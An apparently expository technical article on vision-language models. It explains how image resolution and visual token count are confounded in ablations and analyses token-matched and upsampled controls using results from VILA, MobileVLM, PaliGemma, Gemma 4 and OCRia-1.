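# Token-Count-Matched Controls for Image Resolution in Vision-Language Model Ablations

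## Why higher resolution usually means more visual tokens

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as a caption or the total on a photographed receipt. These models often do better on larger images, especially when the question depends on small print or a distant object. But a larger image usually also gives the language model a longer sequence of visual tokens, the vectors that represent parts of the image, so the gain may come from finer detail, the longer sequence, or both. Researchers normally settle such questions with an ablation, an experiment that changes one component of a system and measures the effect on the score. An ablation of image resolution tends to change at least two things, the detail in the image and the number of visual tokens. A token-matched control varies the resolution while keeping the number of visual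 tokens the same.

### From pixels to an answer

Most open models connect a vision encoder to a language model through a connector. The vision encoder cuts the image into patches, small squares often 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a feature vector. It is usually a vision transformer, a network in which the patches exchange information, so the vector for a patch on a dog's ear also carries some information about the rest of the dog. The connector, often a two-layer network, then maps these vectors into the language model's input space and may reduce their number. The language model receives the resulting visual tokens in one sequence with the words of the question and generates the answer. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model family from Alibaba, and *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), on a family from Shanghai AI Laboratory, both describe this arrangement.

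The number of visual tokens is a matter of arithmetic. For an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, a patch side of p, and a connector that turns each r by r block of neighbouring patches into one token,

$$N = \frac{HW}{p^2 r^2}$$

With p = 14 and no reduction (r = 1), a square 224 px image gives 16 × 16 = 256 tokens, and a 336 px image gives 24 × 24 = 576. At 448 px, the encoder produces 32 × 32 = 1,024 vectors. If the connector passes them all on, the language model receives 1,024 tokens. If the connector merges each 2 × 2 block into one token, the language model receives 256, the same number as for the 224 px image without reduction.

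Each token nominally represents a square whose side, in pixels, is the product p × r. This product is 14 in LLaVA-1.5, 28 in InternVL3.5 and 32 in Qwen3-VL.

The formula is slightly idealised. Image sides rarely divide evenly, so software rounds, and the blocks need not be square. The models in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) use 384 px tiles, each of which gives 27 × 27 = 729 vectors, and combine these in one-by-three blocks to get 243 tokens per tile. Some connectors average neighbouring features or stack them into a longer vector, but others don't use blocks and instead query the features with a fixed set of learned vectors or merge similar features.

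The number of visual tokens grows with the product of the image's height and width, so doubling both quadruples the count. *Demystifying Multimodal Learning* (2026) reports that going from 336 to 1,024 px per side produces almost ten times as many tokens. *ERASE* (Lee, Min and Kim, 2026) notes that the compute needed for attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information, grows with the square of the sequence length. *CARES* (Kimhi, Shabtay and colleagues, 2025) finds that visual tokens can make up 99% of what a language model processes before it begins to answer. Researchers are therefore interested in reducing the number of visual tokens to save compute.

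Token count does not measure all the visual information the language model receives, though. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of its encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers. This puts more information in existing positions without lengthening the sequence.

### Fixed squares, tiles and continuous resizing

Models differ in how they fit images of different sizes to the encoder. This step, called the frontend, determines whether a larger image produces more tokens.

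The oldest method is a fixed square input. Early models borrowed pretrained encoders that worked at only one size. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes LLaVA-1.5 as padding every image to a square and scaling it to 336 px, which yields 576 tokens regardless of the original image's size. The designer sets the resolution, and raising it requires building a model with a larger input square. That model has more patches and, unless the connector compensates, more tokens.

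Tiling keeps the fixed-size encoder and runs it several times. InternVL 1.5 introduced the version that matters most here. According to *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (2024), it cut images into tiles of 448 px, up to 12 in training and up to 40 at test time. The encoder processes each tile separately, so patches on either side of a tile border exchange no information until they reach the language model. Each tile produces 1,024 vectors, which the connector reduces to 256 tokens. When there is more than one tile, the model also receives a small copy of the whole image as an extra tile. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, allowed 12 tiles, which with the extra one makes at most 13 × 256 = 3,328 tokens. The count moves only in jumps of 256, and not always when one would expect. InternVL chooses the grid of tiles by the image's shape and consults its area only to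 break ties, so a larger copy of the same picture may well get the same grid. (The Flash variant of InternVL3.5 adds a further twist, a small classifier that cuts some tiles to 64 tokens.)

Continuous resizing drops the fixed input size. The first Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 px, but from Qwen2-VL onwards the encoder has used position encoding that works for a grid of any shape, and the connector merges each 2 × 2 block of features. One token covers 28 × 28 px in Qwen2.5-VL, according to the formula in *VTCBench* (2025). Qwen3-VL uses patches of 16 px, so one token covers 32 × 32 px, and *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (Alonso and Lapata, 2026) gives the count as ⌈H/32⌉ × ⌈W/32⌉. An image of 1,024 × 768 px becomes 768 tokens, and doubling both dimensions gives 3,072. Token count follows pixel count most directly with this method, far more so than with tiling, as the ranges that Zhao and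 colleagues measured for the two families confirm.

### What "resolution" can mean

Papers use "resolution" for at least three quantities. *Source detail* is the finest structure present in the image, which enlarging the image cannot add. The *encoder grid* is the number of patches across and down that the vision encoder processes. The *token count* is the number of visual tokens that enter the language model for one image. Giving a Qwen model a larger photograph normally raises all three, which is presumably why papers have long used one word for them.

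They do come apart. Take a square photograph of a shop receipt and an encoder with 14 px patches that accepts both 224 and 448 px:

| Condition | Source detail | Encoder grid | Reduction | Token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Photograph at 448 px | 448 px | 32 × 32 | 2 × 2 | 256 |
| B. Shrunk to 224 px, enlarged again to 448 px | 224 px | 32 × 32 | 2 × 2 | 256 |
| C. Shrunk to 224 px and left there | 224 px | 16 × 16 | none | 256 |
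| D. Photograph at 448 px | 448 px | 32 × 32 | none | 1,024 |

A and B differ only in source detail. The prices on the receipt are blurred in B, but in both cases the encoder processes 1,024 patches and the language model receives 256 tokens. B and C show the same blurred receipt and also produce 256 tokens each, but B uses a 32 × 32 grid of patches and C uses a 16 × 16 grid. A and D have the same image and patch grid, but only A's connector merges tokens.

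The step from B to C changes the reduction as well as the grid. Token count is the number of patches divided by r², so enlarging the grid at a fixed token count requires more reduction. No experiment can therefore vary the grid at a fixed token count without also changing the connector, and this causes most of the difficulty with token-matched controls. The naive resolution ablation compares C (224 px) with D (448 px) using the same connector, so detail, grid and token count all increase together.

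### Token budgets in Gemma 4

Some current models make the separation explicit by letting the user choose the token count. Gemma 4, an open-weight family from Google DeepMind, offers budgets of 70, 140, 280, 560 and 1,120 tokens per image. The versions with a vision encoder use 16 px patches and average each 3 × 3 block of patch features into one token, so each token covers 48 × 48 px. Google's developer guide *Vision understanding* gives the limit for a 280-token budget as 2,520 patches.

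The image is then resized to suit the budget, whatever its original size. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the rule. For a budget of N_max, the software computes the scaling factor

$$f = \sqrt{\frac{N_{\max} \cdot 48^2}{HW}}$$

multiplies both sides of the image by f, and rounds each down to a multiple of 48. The report's own illustration uses a toy budget of 10: a wide image comes out as 2 × 4 blocks of 48 px, the encoder processes 72 patches, and the language model receives 8 tokens.

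The rule allows f to exceed 1, so it can enlarge small images. At the largest budget, a 224 px square is resized to 1,584 px, giving 99 × 99 patches and 1,089 tokens, but it contains no more detail than before. A 4,000 px photograph at the same setting is also resized to 1,584 px and gets 1,089 tokens. Alonso and Lapata treat Gemma's count as independent of the image's dimensions, which is correct for size, but rounding makes the count vary slightly with shape. At a budget of 280, a square image gets 256 tokens and one twice as wide as it is tall gets 253. For the Qwen models in the same experiments, they shrank images that exceeded a budget but did not enlarge the others, so a small table could use far fewer tokens in Qwen than in Gemma under the same nominal budget.

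Models therefore represent the same 896 px square in very different ways. Gemma 3, the previous generation, always works at 896 px. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the model averages a 64 × 64 grid down to 16 × 16.

| Model | Size at the encoder | Encoder grid | Token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 px | 24 × 24 | 576 |
| Gemma 3, without optional extra crops | 896 px | 64 × 64 | 256 |
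| Gemma 4, budget 280 | 768 px | 48 × 48 | 256 |
| Gemma 4, budget 1,120 | 1,584 px | 99 × 99 | 1,089 |
| Qwen3-VL | 896 px | 56 × 56 | 784 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 896 px | 64 × 64 | 1,024 |
| InternVL3.5 | four tiles and a thumbnail, 448 px each | five of 32 × 32 | 1,280 |

Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL have the same encoder grid, but their token counts differ fourfold. LLaVA-1.5 has the smallest grid in the table but more than twice as many tokens as Gemma 3.

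Raising a model's visual token budget can increase both image resolution and token count, so it does not isolate the effect of resolution. When the budget rises from 280 to 1,120, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 improves from 82.8 to 92.0 on InfographicVQA, a benchmark of questions about infographics, but only from 75.8 to 76.9 on MMMU Pro, which covers many academic subjects. The 12-billion-parameter version, which has no vision encoder and projects 48-pixel squares almost directly into the language model, gains nearly 30 points on InfographicVQA. More legible small print may explain most of the improvement on infographics. But a large infographic also gets about four times as many tokens, and a crowded page might need them to hold its contents even if every letter were already sharp.

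Longer visual sequences may themselves lower scores. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a model that uses Gemma 4's encoder to turn images, text and video into vectors for search. Its developers trained it with 280 tokens per image and 140 per video frame, then varied the budget at inference on an intermediate checkpoint. Scores on visual documents kept rising well past 280 tokens, scores on images began to level off, and scores on video fell between 280 and 560, even though the frames were finer. The paper suggests that very long sequences dilute attention and the averaged output vector. That is a conjecture, and unfamiliarity would explain the drop equally well, since the model had never trained on frames of 560 tokens.

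Token budgets can also make published results harder to compare because the defaults can change. On Hugging Face, lucianommartins proposed quadrupling the default for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model in *Raise per-image vision soft-token budget from 280 to 1120*. Readers can't determine the token count from "Gemma 4 at default settings" without knowing the configuration version.

### Ablations and comparisons between models

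The link between resolution and token count matters whenever someone credits a result to resolution. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a small Spanish-language cybersecurity model for which swapping the vision encoder had more effect than anything else its developers tried. But the swap changed the pretraining, the handling of image size and the token budget together, and the developers say in the paper that the design "separates none of them". The follow-up they propose, one encoder at several input resolutions, would hold pretraining constant, but detail would still be tied to token count unless the connector compensated. Interpretability research, which studies the mechanisms inside a model, has the same problem when it compares two models. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) found that object localization depends on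 a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens), which sit in the early to middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 and in the middle to late layers of InternVL-3.5. LLaVA-1.5 received 576 tokens from a single view, while InternVL-3.5 received up to 1,792 from as many as six tiles and a thumbnail. The models also have different encoders and language models, so the comparison can't show which of these differences explains the difference in depth. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* compares the same two families but restricts InternVL3.5 to one 448 px view, which leaves it with 256 tokens against LLaVA's 576. InternVL is therefore the higher-resolution model in both studies, but it has up to about three times LLaVA's tokens in the first and fewer than half in the second.

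## What a token-matched comparison can and cannot show

Holding the token count fixed rules out the longer sequence as an explanation for a resolution gain, but it introduces a new difference between the two conditions. To match the smaller image's token count, the connector must apply a reduction operator to the larger image, which turns many encoder features into fewer visual tokens. The smaller image usually has no such step. If the larger image scores better, the gain may come from the higher resolution or from the operator.

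### Three of four variables still change

Suppose that the training data, the language model and everything else stay the same. The benchmark score is then a function of four variables,

$$S = f(d, g, n, o)$$

where d is source detail, g the encoder grid, n the token count and o the reduction operator. The naive ablation changes d, g and n. The usual token-matched pair holds n fixed but changes d, g and o.

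For the shop receipt in the previous section, the matched pair is condition A (448 px, 2 × 2 reduction) against condition C (224 px, no reduction). Condition B, the blurred receipt enlarged to 448 px, is an upsampled control. Writing S with a subscript for the score in each condition,

$$S_A - S_C = (S_A - S_B) + (S_B - S_C)$$

The first difference is the effect of detail alone, while the second combines the effects of the larger grid and the operator. Running the 224 px image through the same operator wouldn't separate those two effects, because a 2 × 2 reduction would leave it with 64 tokens instead of 256. The published pairs discussed below have no condition B.

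I think an operator can raise scores even though it can only discard or rearrange the information the encoder has extracted. The measured gain from a larger image could therefore be too large, despite the reasonable argument that the operator only loses information and so makes the gain, if anything, too small.

A connector with extra layers can put the same information into a form the language model uses more easily, and in one of the experiments below, some scores rise when the connector cuts the number of tokens to a quarter.

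Even the effect of detail isn't a single number, since it depends on how many tokens are available to carry it. Zhao and colleagues gave InternVL3.5-8B native images and the same images shrunk to 224 px and enlarged again, at seven limits on the number of tiles. On V* Bench, which asks about the attributes and positions of objects in high-resolution images, the native images led by 7.3 points at the lowest limit (53.4 against 46.1) and by 30.9 at the highest (83.8 against 52.9). A pair matched at a low token count would therefore suggest a modest benefit from detail, and a pair matched at a high count a very large one. (More tiles also mean a larger encoder grid, so token count isn't the only thing that grows here.)

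Studies of token count have the same problem in reverse. Li, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters*, kept the encoder and image size fixed and trained models whose connectors reduced 576 features to between 1 and 144 tokens. In their fitted law, the reducible part of the error is proportional to the token count raised to the power −β. They found β = 0.015 for visual reasoning and 0.048 for reading text, so cutting the tokens to a quarter raises that part of the error by about 2% for visual reasoning and 7% for reading text. Token count therefore matters more for reading text than for visual reasoning. Resolution also tends to matter most for reading text, so an unmatched ablation is least trustworthy on that task.

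But β also depended on the operator. With PruMerge, a training-free method that filters out tokens, Li and colleagues got a β of 0.008 for visual reasoning when they kept the law's other constants fixed and 0.041 when they refitted everything. Zhao and colleagues object that such fits mix the effect of more tokens with the effect of changing the model.

### How much of the image each token covers

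Equal token counts don't guarantee equal spatial granularity, meaning the size, shape and regularity of token footprints. A footprint is the part of the image whose features the connector combines directly into one token. With a grid operator, such as averaging or concatenating square blocks, each of 256 tokens covers 1/256 of the scene in both conditions, which is 14 × 14 pixels at 224 px and 28 × 28 at 448 px. A price tag that fills one footprint at the lower resolution still fills one at the higher resolution, but with four times as many pixels.

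Keeping the share constant is useful, but it can also hide gains that higher resolution would otherwise bring. *ResVision* (2026) describes a counting test in which between 6 and 20 objects lie across ten horizontal token positions. The language model counted correctly in at least 93% of cases with fewer than one object per token, in 27% with exactly one, and never with more than one. A linear readout trained on the same tokens recovered every count, so the tokens held the information but the language model failed to use it. Extra pixels behind each token might not help with a failure like this, so a matched comparison could show no gain on a counting task even if the model would do much better with a larger image and more tokens.

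With resamplers and token merging, even the share of the image each token covers varies. A resampler's learned query can draw on the whole grid, while merging tends to produce tokens that cover large areas of a plain wall and small areas of a crowd. *RVLM* (Khosla, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared token pruning, merging and a hybrid of the two with its own method, which pools patches within regions of similar appearance. Token counts were matched for each image. All the methods performed comparably on questions about images, but the performance of pruning and merging fell sharply on pointing, segmentation and depth estimation, where the model must know where things are. Only the region model had trained with its own kind of token, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap.

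The choice of operator also matters on ordinary benchmarks. In *Towards Lossless Ultimate Vision Token Compression for VLMs* (2025), replacing the proposed merging step with an older merging method at a similar compression ratio lowered the average score by 2.53 points, and replacing it with uniform downsampling lowered the score by 1.22 points. Differences of this size could easily be mistaken for a small resolution effect.

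### VILA's three conditions

*VILA* (2023), a study of how to train vision-language models, includes a small resolution experiment under the heading "Image resolution matters, not #tokens". It used versions of CLIP-L, a vision encoder from OpenAI, and three combinations of image size and connector:

| Image | Connector | Token count | TextVQA | OKVQA | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 px | linear | 256 | 41.6 | 49.9 | 116.0 |
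| 336 px | linear | 576 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 117.7 |
| 336 px | 2 × 2 concatenation, then linear | 144 | 45.6 | 49.3 | 115.7 |

TextVQA asks about text in photographs and OKVQA asks questions that need outside knowledge. The COCO column is a captioning score, not a percentage.

The evidence for the heading's claim is that the 336 px image with 144 tokens scores 4.0 points higher on TextVQA than the 224 px image with 256. The token counts aren't equal, but the larger image has 44% fewer, so if extra tokens help at all, an exact match would probably have widened the gap.

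The second half of the heading is much weaker. At 336 px, reducing the sequence from 576 tokens to 144 lowers the TextVQA score by 4.2 points, slightly more than the 4.0 that the larger image gains over the smaller one. (The paper's text gives the loss as 3%, which doesn't match its table.) The naive gain of 8.2 points therefore splits into 4.0 for the larger image with a reduced sequence and 4.2 for removing the reduction. This split depends on the order of the steps. A fourth condition, the 224 px image reduced to 64 tokens, would allow the calculation in the other order and could give a different split.

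*NVILA* (2024), on the successor to VILA, nevertheless cites the earlier work for the stronger claim that a 2 × 2 reduction cuts the tokens fourfold "without sacrificing accuracy". This is roughly true on OKVQA, where accuracy falls by 0.4 points, but not on TextVQA.

The connector also differs. Concatenating four features makes a vector four times as long, so the linear layer after it needs four times as many weights. A separate ablation in VILA gives a rough idea of how much a connector can matter. Replacing a Transformer block with a single linear layer raised TextVQA from 38.5 to 39.7, a gain well short of 4.0 points, and one that came from the simpler connector. The flat OKVQA scores are also evidence against a general improvement from the new connector, although OKVQA may be insensitive to any visual change at this level. Finer detail probably did help VILA read text, but the table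 doesn't establish how much, and it gives no reason to think that token count is irrelevant.

### MobileVLM's exact match at 144 tokens

*MobileVLM* (Chu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) made the token counts exactly equal. Its model for phones takes a 336 px image and reduces the 24 × 24 grid of features to 12 × 12 with a convolution, a small learned filter that moves across the grid two steps at a time. The alternative shrinks the image to 168 px, which gives 12 × 12 patches directly. The model scored higher with the 336 px image on all six benchmarks.

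Other experiments in the paper use the same 1.4-billion-parameter language model and make the result easier to interpret. GQA tests reasoning about everyday scenes, and MMBench covers a broad range of visual skills.

| Image | Connector | Token count | TextVQA | GQA | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336 px | two linear layers | 576 | 43.7 | 56.9 | 52.8 |
| 336 px | downsampling, final design | 144 | 41.5 | 56.1 | 53.2 |
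| 336 px | downsampling, two layers fewer | 144 | 40.2 | 54.9 | 50.3 |
| 224 px | two linear layers | 256 | 40.9 | 55.8 | 50.9 |
| 168 px | not specified | 144 | 37.1 | 53.9 | 46.7 |

With token counts matched, the gain is 4.4 points on TextVQA, 2.2 on GQA and 6.5 on MMBench. If fine detail is the cause, it is odd that the largest gain is on MMBench, a general benchmark. In VILA's table, the benefit was almost entirely in reading text.

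The encoder is one possible cause. CLIP-L comes in versions for 224 px and 336 px, but not for 168 px. It has a learned position vector for each patch in its training grid, so using a 12 × 12 grid requires adjusting those vectors. Chu and colleagues also kept the encoder frozen throughout training, so it could not adapt.

The scores are consistent with a penalty of this kind. With the plain connector, going from 336 to 224 px lowers the TextVQA score by 2.8 points and the MMBench score by 1.9. Going from 224 to 168 px lowers them by another 3.8 and 4.2 points, even though the reduction is proportionally smaller. Per halving of the image side, the TextVQA loss rises from about 4.8 points to 9.2, and the MMBench loss from about 3.2 to 10.1. This comparison assumes that the 168 px condition also used the plain connector. Diminishing returns could produce the same pattern, since each lost pixel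 may matter more when few remain, and the paper has no result that separates the two explanations.

The connector may also explain some of the gain. Removing two layers from the downsampling design, with the image size and token count unchanged, lowers scores by 1.3 points on TextVQA, 1.2 on GQA and 2.9 on MMBench. With that weaker connector, the matched gain shrinks to 3.1 points on TextVQA, 1.0 on GQA and 3.6 on MMBench. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the gain reverses, with the larger image scoring 52.9 and the smaller 53.1. The final design also scores higher than the full 576 tokens, by 0.4 points on MMBench and 1.1 on ScienceQA. Discarding tokens is unlikely to be the reason, so the added layers probably contribute something unrelated to resolution.

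MobileVLM provides a check on VILA through a similar comparison, with the encoder at its intended image size in both conditions. The 336 px image with 144 tokens beats the 224 px image with 256 tokens by 0.6 points on TextVQA, compared with 4.0 in VILA. With MobileVLM's larger language model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, the difference is 2.2 points. The higher-resolution image scores better in all three cases, but the size of the advantage depends on the rest of the system.

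### When the operator penalises the larger image

The bias can also run the other way. *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of removing the same fraction of Qwen2-VL-7B's visual tokens. The first was shrinking the image, and the second was keeping the large image and applying one of four methods that prune or merge tokens without retraining. Both conditions included the model's built-in 2 × 2 merging, so the difference between the two conditions was the added method.

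With 75% of the tokens removed, the shrunken image scored 75.0 on MMBench, against 73.7 for the best of the four methods. Liao and colleagues conclude that many benchmark questions don't need fine detail. That is plausible for MMBench, but it can't fully explain the results on OCRBench, which tests reading text. Shrinking the image lowered the OCRBench score from 80.7 to 64.9, so detail evidently mattered. The best method applied to the large image scored only 52.5, so it apparently removed more information than the extra resolution added.

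ChartQA, which asks about charts, gives the opposite result. The best method beat the shrunken image 66.9 to 65.0 at the same reduction, and 30.0 to 12.7 with 93.75% of the tokens removed. If these comparisons measured the effect of resolution, they would imply that higher resolution makes models worse at reading text and better at reading charts.

The same caution applies to current models. Khosla and colleagues report that region tokens outperform patch tokens at a fixed token budget because they leave room for larger images, so the comparison again changes both resolution and operator. But they trained the two versions identically and also compared them on the same images. In that comparison, region tokens scored 0.7 points higher averaged over task families but 4.9 points lower on InfographicVQA, where larger regions sometimes absorbed small text.

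### Rival explanations for a matched gain

Before crediting a token-matched gain to finer detail, an experimenter has to exclude at least four other causes.

- Added parameters. The larger image often comes with a larger connector, as in both VILA and MobileVLM. Extra capacity doesn't always help: when Chu and colleagues added two more convolutional blocks to their final design, TextVQA fell from 41.5 to 40.8. A fair comparison gives the smaller image a connector of similar size and depth, for example MobileVLM's convolutions without the downsampling step.
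- Encoder compute. A larger image gives the encoder more patches to compare, and that extra processing might improve the features even if the image contains no new detail. Li and colleagues found no gain from repeating four compressed tokens several times, which suggests that extra positions alone do little for the language model, but their test didn't touch the encoder. An upsampled control does, since it holds encoder compute fixed while removing the detail.
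- Encoder mismatch. An encoder may work badly at a size it never met in training, and the loss then looks like a benefit of the other size. Fixed-size encoders such as CLIP are the most exposed. Encoders trained on many sizes are safer, though only within the range they trained on.
- Changed token statistics. Averaging, concatenation and merging alter the lengths of the token vectors and their similarity to one another, and a language model may find the new vectors easier or harder to use. The risk is greatest when the operator joins a finished model without retraining, as in the experiments of Liao and colleagues. Retraining brings a difficulty of its own: *NVILA* suggests that stronger reduction makes the connector substantially harder to train, in which case a poorly trained connector could hide a real benefit of resolution.

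## Varying image detail without changing the token sequence

The upsampled control avoids most of these rival explanations because it degrades the image without changing the model. It measures only how much of a 448 px model's score depends on detail that a 224 px image can't hold.

1. Shrink each image to 224 px. A 448 px square has 200,704 pixels and a 224 px square has 50,176, so three quarters of the pixel values disappear.
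2. Enlarge the small image to 448 px by interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones and so adds no detail.
3. Run the unchanged 448 px model on the result, and subtract its score from the score on the original images.

When an image is downsampled by half and then upsampled to its original size, a 12 px high digit on a shop receipt shrinks to 6 px and returns to 12 px blurred, so an 8 may look like a 3. Only the source detail changes, while the encoder grid, reduction operator, token count and compute stay the same.

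Preprocessing software can break this control without warning. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, needed to reproduce the exact pixels that a model's encoder had received. A standard bicubic resize differed from the model's own resize by up to three grey levels, so they used the model's own code. Some models, such as InternVL3.5's Flash variant, also set the token count according to image content, so a blurred tile might get fewer tokens than a sharp one. Logging the token count for every image reveals any mismatch. Zhao and colleagues did so for 3,437 combinations of question and tile limit, and the token sequences matched at every level of detail.

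### Blur and unfamiliar input

The control can overstate how much image detail contributes to the score. A model trained mostly on sharp photographs may handle a smooth, interpolated image badly partly because such images are unfamiliar, so the drop in score would reflect both unfamiliarity and lost information.

How much this matters varies by model. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, enlarged the images for 1,000 benchmark questions by factors of 1.5 to 6, again by bicubic interpolation. Several models improved at a factor of 1.5 and then declined, while others got worse from the start. The test doesn't isolate blur, because token count rose with image size in many of these models, and software shrinks the image again once it exceeds a model's token limit. But it does show that enlarging an image by interpolation, without adding detail, can raise or lower scores.

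Enlarging an image adds no information about the answer, but it can still help a model answer correctly. *ResVision* offers an explanation based on spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that a pattern completes over a given distance. Enlarging an image by a factor s turns a pattern of frequency f into one of frequency f/s, so an encoder that preserves coarse patterns better than fine ones will pass on more of the detail. In probes of the model Qwen 3.8, the share of a pattern's amplitude that survived into the final visual tokens fell from 0.995 for uniform brightness to 0.447 at eight cycles per token. A linear readout could recover patterns of more than 16 cycles per token just after the patches entered the encoder, but only up to 0.77 cycles per token from the final tokens. Detail in the pixels can therefore be hard to use until it spans more of the token grid.

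Training a second model on the blurred images addresses the unfamiliarity. A model trained only with 224 px detail on a 448 px canvas has had the chance to learn to use such images, so any remaining deficit is much more likely to come from the missing detail. This requires another training run, and it measures how well a model could do without the detail rather than how much an already trained model relies on it.

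### PaliGemma's test of resolution against sequence length

*PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner et al., 2024) used the trained version. PaliGemma is a 3-billion-parameter Google model that resizes every image to a fixed square and passes every patch feature to the language model through a single linear layer. Training began at 224 px, followed by a shorter stage at 448 px for the higher-resolution model. The developers then fine-tuned the model separately on each benchmark task, a step they call transfer. For the control, they repeated the 448 px stage and the transfers, shrinking every image to 224 px and then enlarging it back to 448 px.

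| Condition | Source detail | Encoder grid | Token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 224 px model | 224 px | 16 × 16 | 256 |
| Upsampled control | 224 px | 32 × 32 | 1,024 |
| Ordinary 448 px model | 448 px | 32 × 32 | 1,024 |

The upsampled model scored about halfway between the other two. Beyer and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gain from higher resolution to the extra information in the image and half to the longer sequence, including the compute and capacity it adds. They report that this held for every individual task, not just on average. Their result conflicts with the claim in VILA's heading that resolution matters rather than token count.

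The analysis covered only single-image tasks on which resolution made a significant difference. In the main models, going from 224 to 448 px raised TextVQA from 55.5 to 73.2 and DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, from 43.7 to 78.0, while OKVQA slipped from 63.5 to 63.2. If finer detail and a longer sequence contributed equally, each would account for about 9 of the 17.7 points gained on TextVQA. This is only an illustration, since the ablations used a shorter first training stage and validation data. The selection is reasonable because OKVQA has no gain to divide, but it leaves out any task where finer detail helps and a longer sequence hurts by the same amount.

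Random variation is unlikely to explain the result. Across five transfers with different seeds, the standard deviation was below 0.5 points for most tasks, including 0.2 for TextVQA at both sizes, though it was larger for a few, such as 1.1 for the human-written questions of ChartQA at 448 px. Transfers from three reruns of the first training stage varied by similar amounts. Beyer and colleagues measured this variation only on the ordinary models, but the control would have to be many times noisier to obscure a split of 9 points against 9.

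The source of the second half of the gain is less certain, because moving from the 224 px model to the upsampled one quadruples both the tokens in the language model and the patches in the encoder. Another of the paper's ablations suggests that the change in the encoder contributes. Cutting a 448 px image into four windows, encoding each separately and joining the results gives the same detail and the same 1,024 tokens as encoding the image whole, but it scored worse overall. Like InternVL's tiles, the windows can't exchange information inside the encoder, so encoding the patches together in one large grid evidently has some benefit beyond the added detail and tokens.

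If the baseline was the standard 224 px checkpoint, the upsampled model had also been through the extra training stage, which the baseline had not. In the full recipe, this stage adds 50 million examples and gives more weight to tasks such as reading text and detecting objects. When Beyer and colleagues ran it with the original mixture of tasks, scores fell significantly on only three tasks, but these included DocVQA and ChartQA. On these two, part of the half credited to sequence length may come from the training mixture instead. This does not affect the half credited to detail, because both 448 px models had the same training.

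Repeating only the transfer would probably not have been enough. When the developers fine-tuned the 224 px checkpoint directly at 448 px, it improved considerably but remained far behind the checkpoint that had also gone through the intermediate stage. Adapting to a new kind of input evidently takes more than one small fine-tuning run, and that presumably applies to blur as well as size. The developers also randomised the resizing method throughout training, which should make PaliGemma less sensitive than most models to the choice of interpolation.

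### Sharper pages or more tokens in OCRia-1

A current document model allows a similar comparison without retraining. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter page-transcription model built on Qwen3.5-4B, with each visual token covering 32 × 32 px. Rangapur and colleagues ran the same weights on olmOCR-bench and changed only the page image. The benchmark has 7,010 pass-or-fail tests on 1,403 pages, and "long tiny text" is one of its eight categories.

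| Page image | Tokens per page (median) | Overall | Long tiny text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,288 px render, shrunk | 266 | 45.7 | 7.9 |
| 1,288 px render, shrunk less | 532 | 67.2 | 36.9 |
| 1,288 px render | 1,240 | 83.5 | 92.3 |
| 1,288 px render, enlarged | 2,268 | 84.4 | 93.9 |
| 1,822 px render | 2,451 | 85.9 | 94.2 |

The enlarged render has 83% more tokens than the plain one but no more detail, and it scores 1.6 points higher on tiny text and 0.9 higher overall. The 1,822 px render adds real detail at nearly the same token count, and gains only a further 0.3 points on tiny text but 1.5 overall. Rangapur and colleagues conclude that performance on fine text is limited by the number of tokens per printed character, not by the detail in the pixels.

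The last two token counts differ slightly because the sharper render has 183 more tokens. Correcting for this strengthens their case. Enlargement added 1,028 tokens and raised the tiny-text score by 1.6 points. At that rate, 183 tokens would add about 0.3 points, which accounts for the entire apparent gain from sharpness. For the overall score, the same calculation gives less than 0.2 points, leaving about 1.3 points attributable to detail.

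The small differences are less reliable. Every score comes from a single run with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. If the eight categories were equal in size, each would have about 880 tests, and 0.3 points would be two or three tests. When the same developers compared two versions of their model on 1,578 documents from another benchmark, the 95% interval extended almost half a point either side of the estimate. By that rough standard, the true difference behind the 0.3 points could easily be zero, or it could be a modest benefit. Tiny text also has little room to improve above 92%.

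The overall score is the average of the eight categories, so the seven other than tiny text must have gained an average of about 0.8 points from enlargement and 1.7 from the sharper render. In those categories, unlike in tiny text, added detail helped roughly twice as much as extra tokens. One possible reason for the difference is that the ordinary render already resolved the letters in tiny text. At 1,288 px, an 11-inch page has about 117 dots per inch, which makes 10-point type about 16 px tall and 4-point type between 6 and 7 px. Small print at that size is crowded but often legible, so spreading it over more tokens could help more than sharpening it.

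The table doesn't isolate the effect of losing the strokes themselves, because the images at 532 and 266 tokens, where the steep drop occurs, lost detail and tokens together. A proper upsampled control would enlarge the 532-token image to fill 1,240 tokens and show how much of the fall from 92.3 to 36.9 this recovers. If tokens per glyph alone caused the fall, enlarging the image would recover nearly all of it.

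The model's unfamiliarity with large pages is probably not distorting these results much. Even the ordinary render was larger than the 1,024 px pages (about 800 tokens) used to fine-tune the model on real documents at that stage. But when the developers trained two test versions on the same pages, one at 1,024 px and one at 1,536 px, hardly any transcription score differed by more than about a point.

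### Objects and text under strong downsampling

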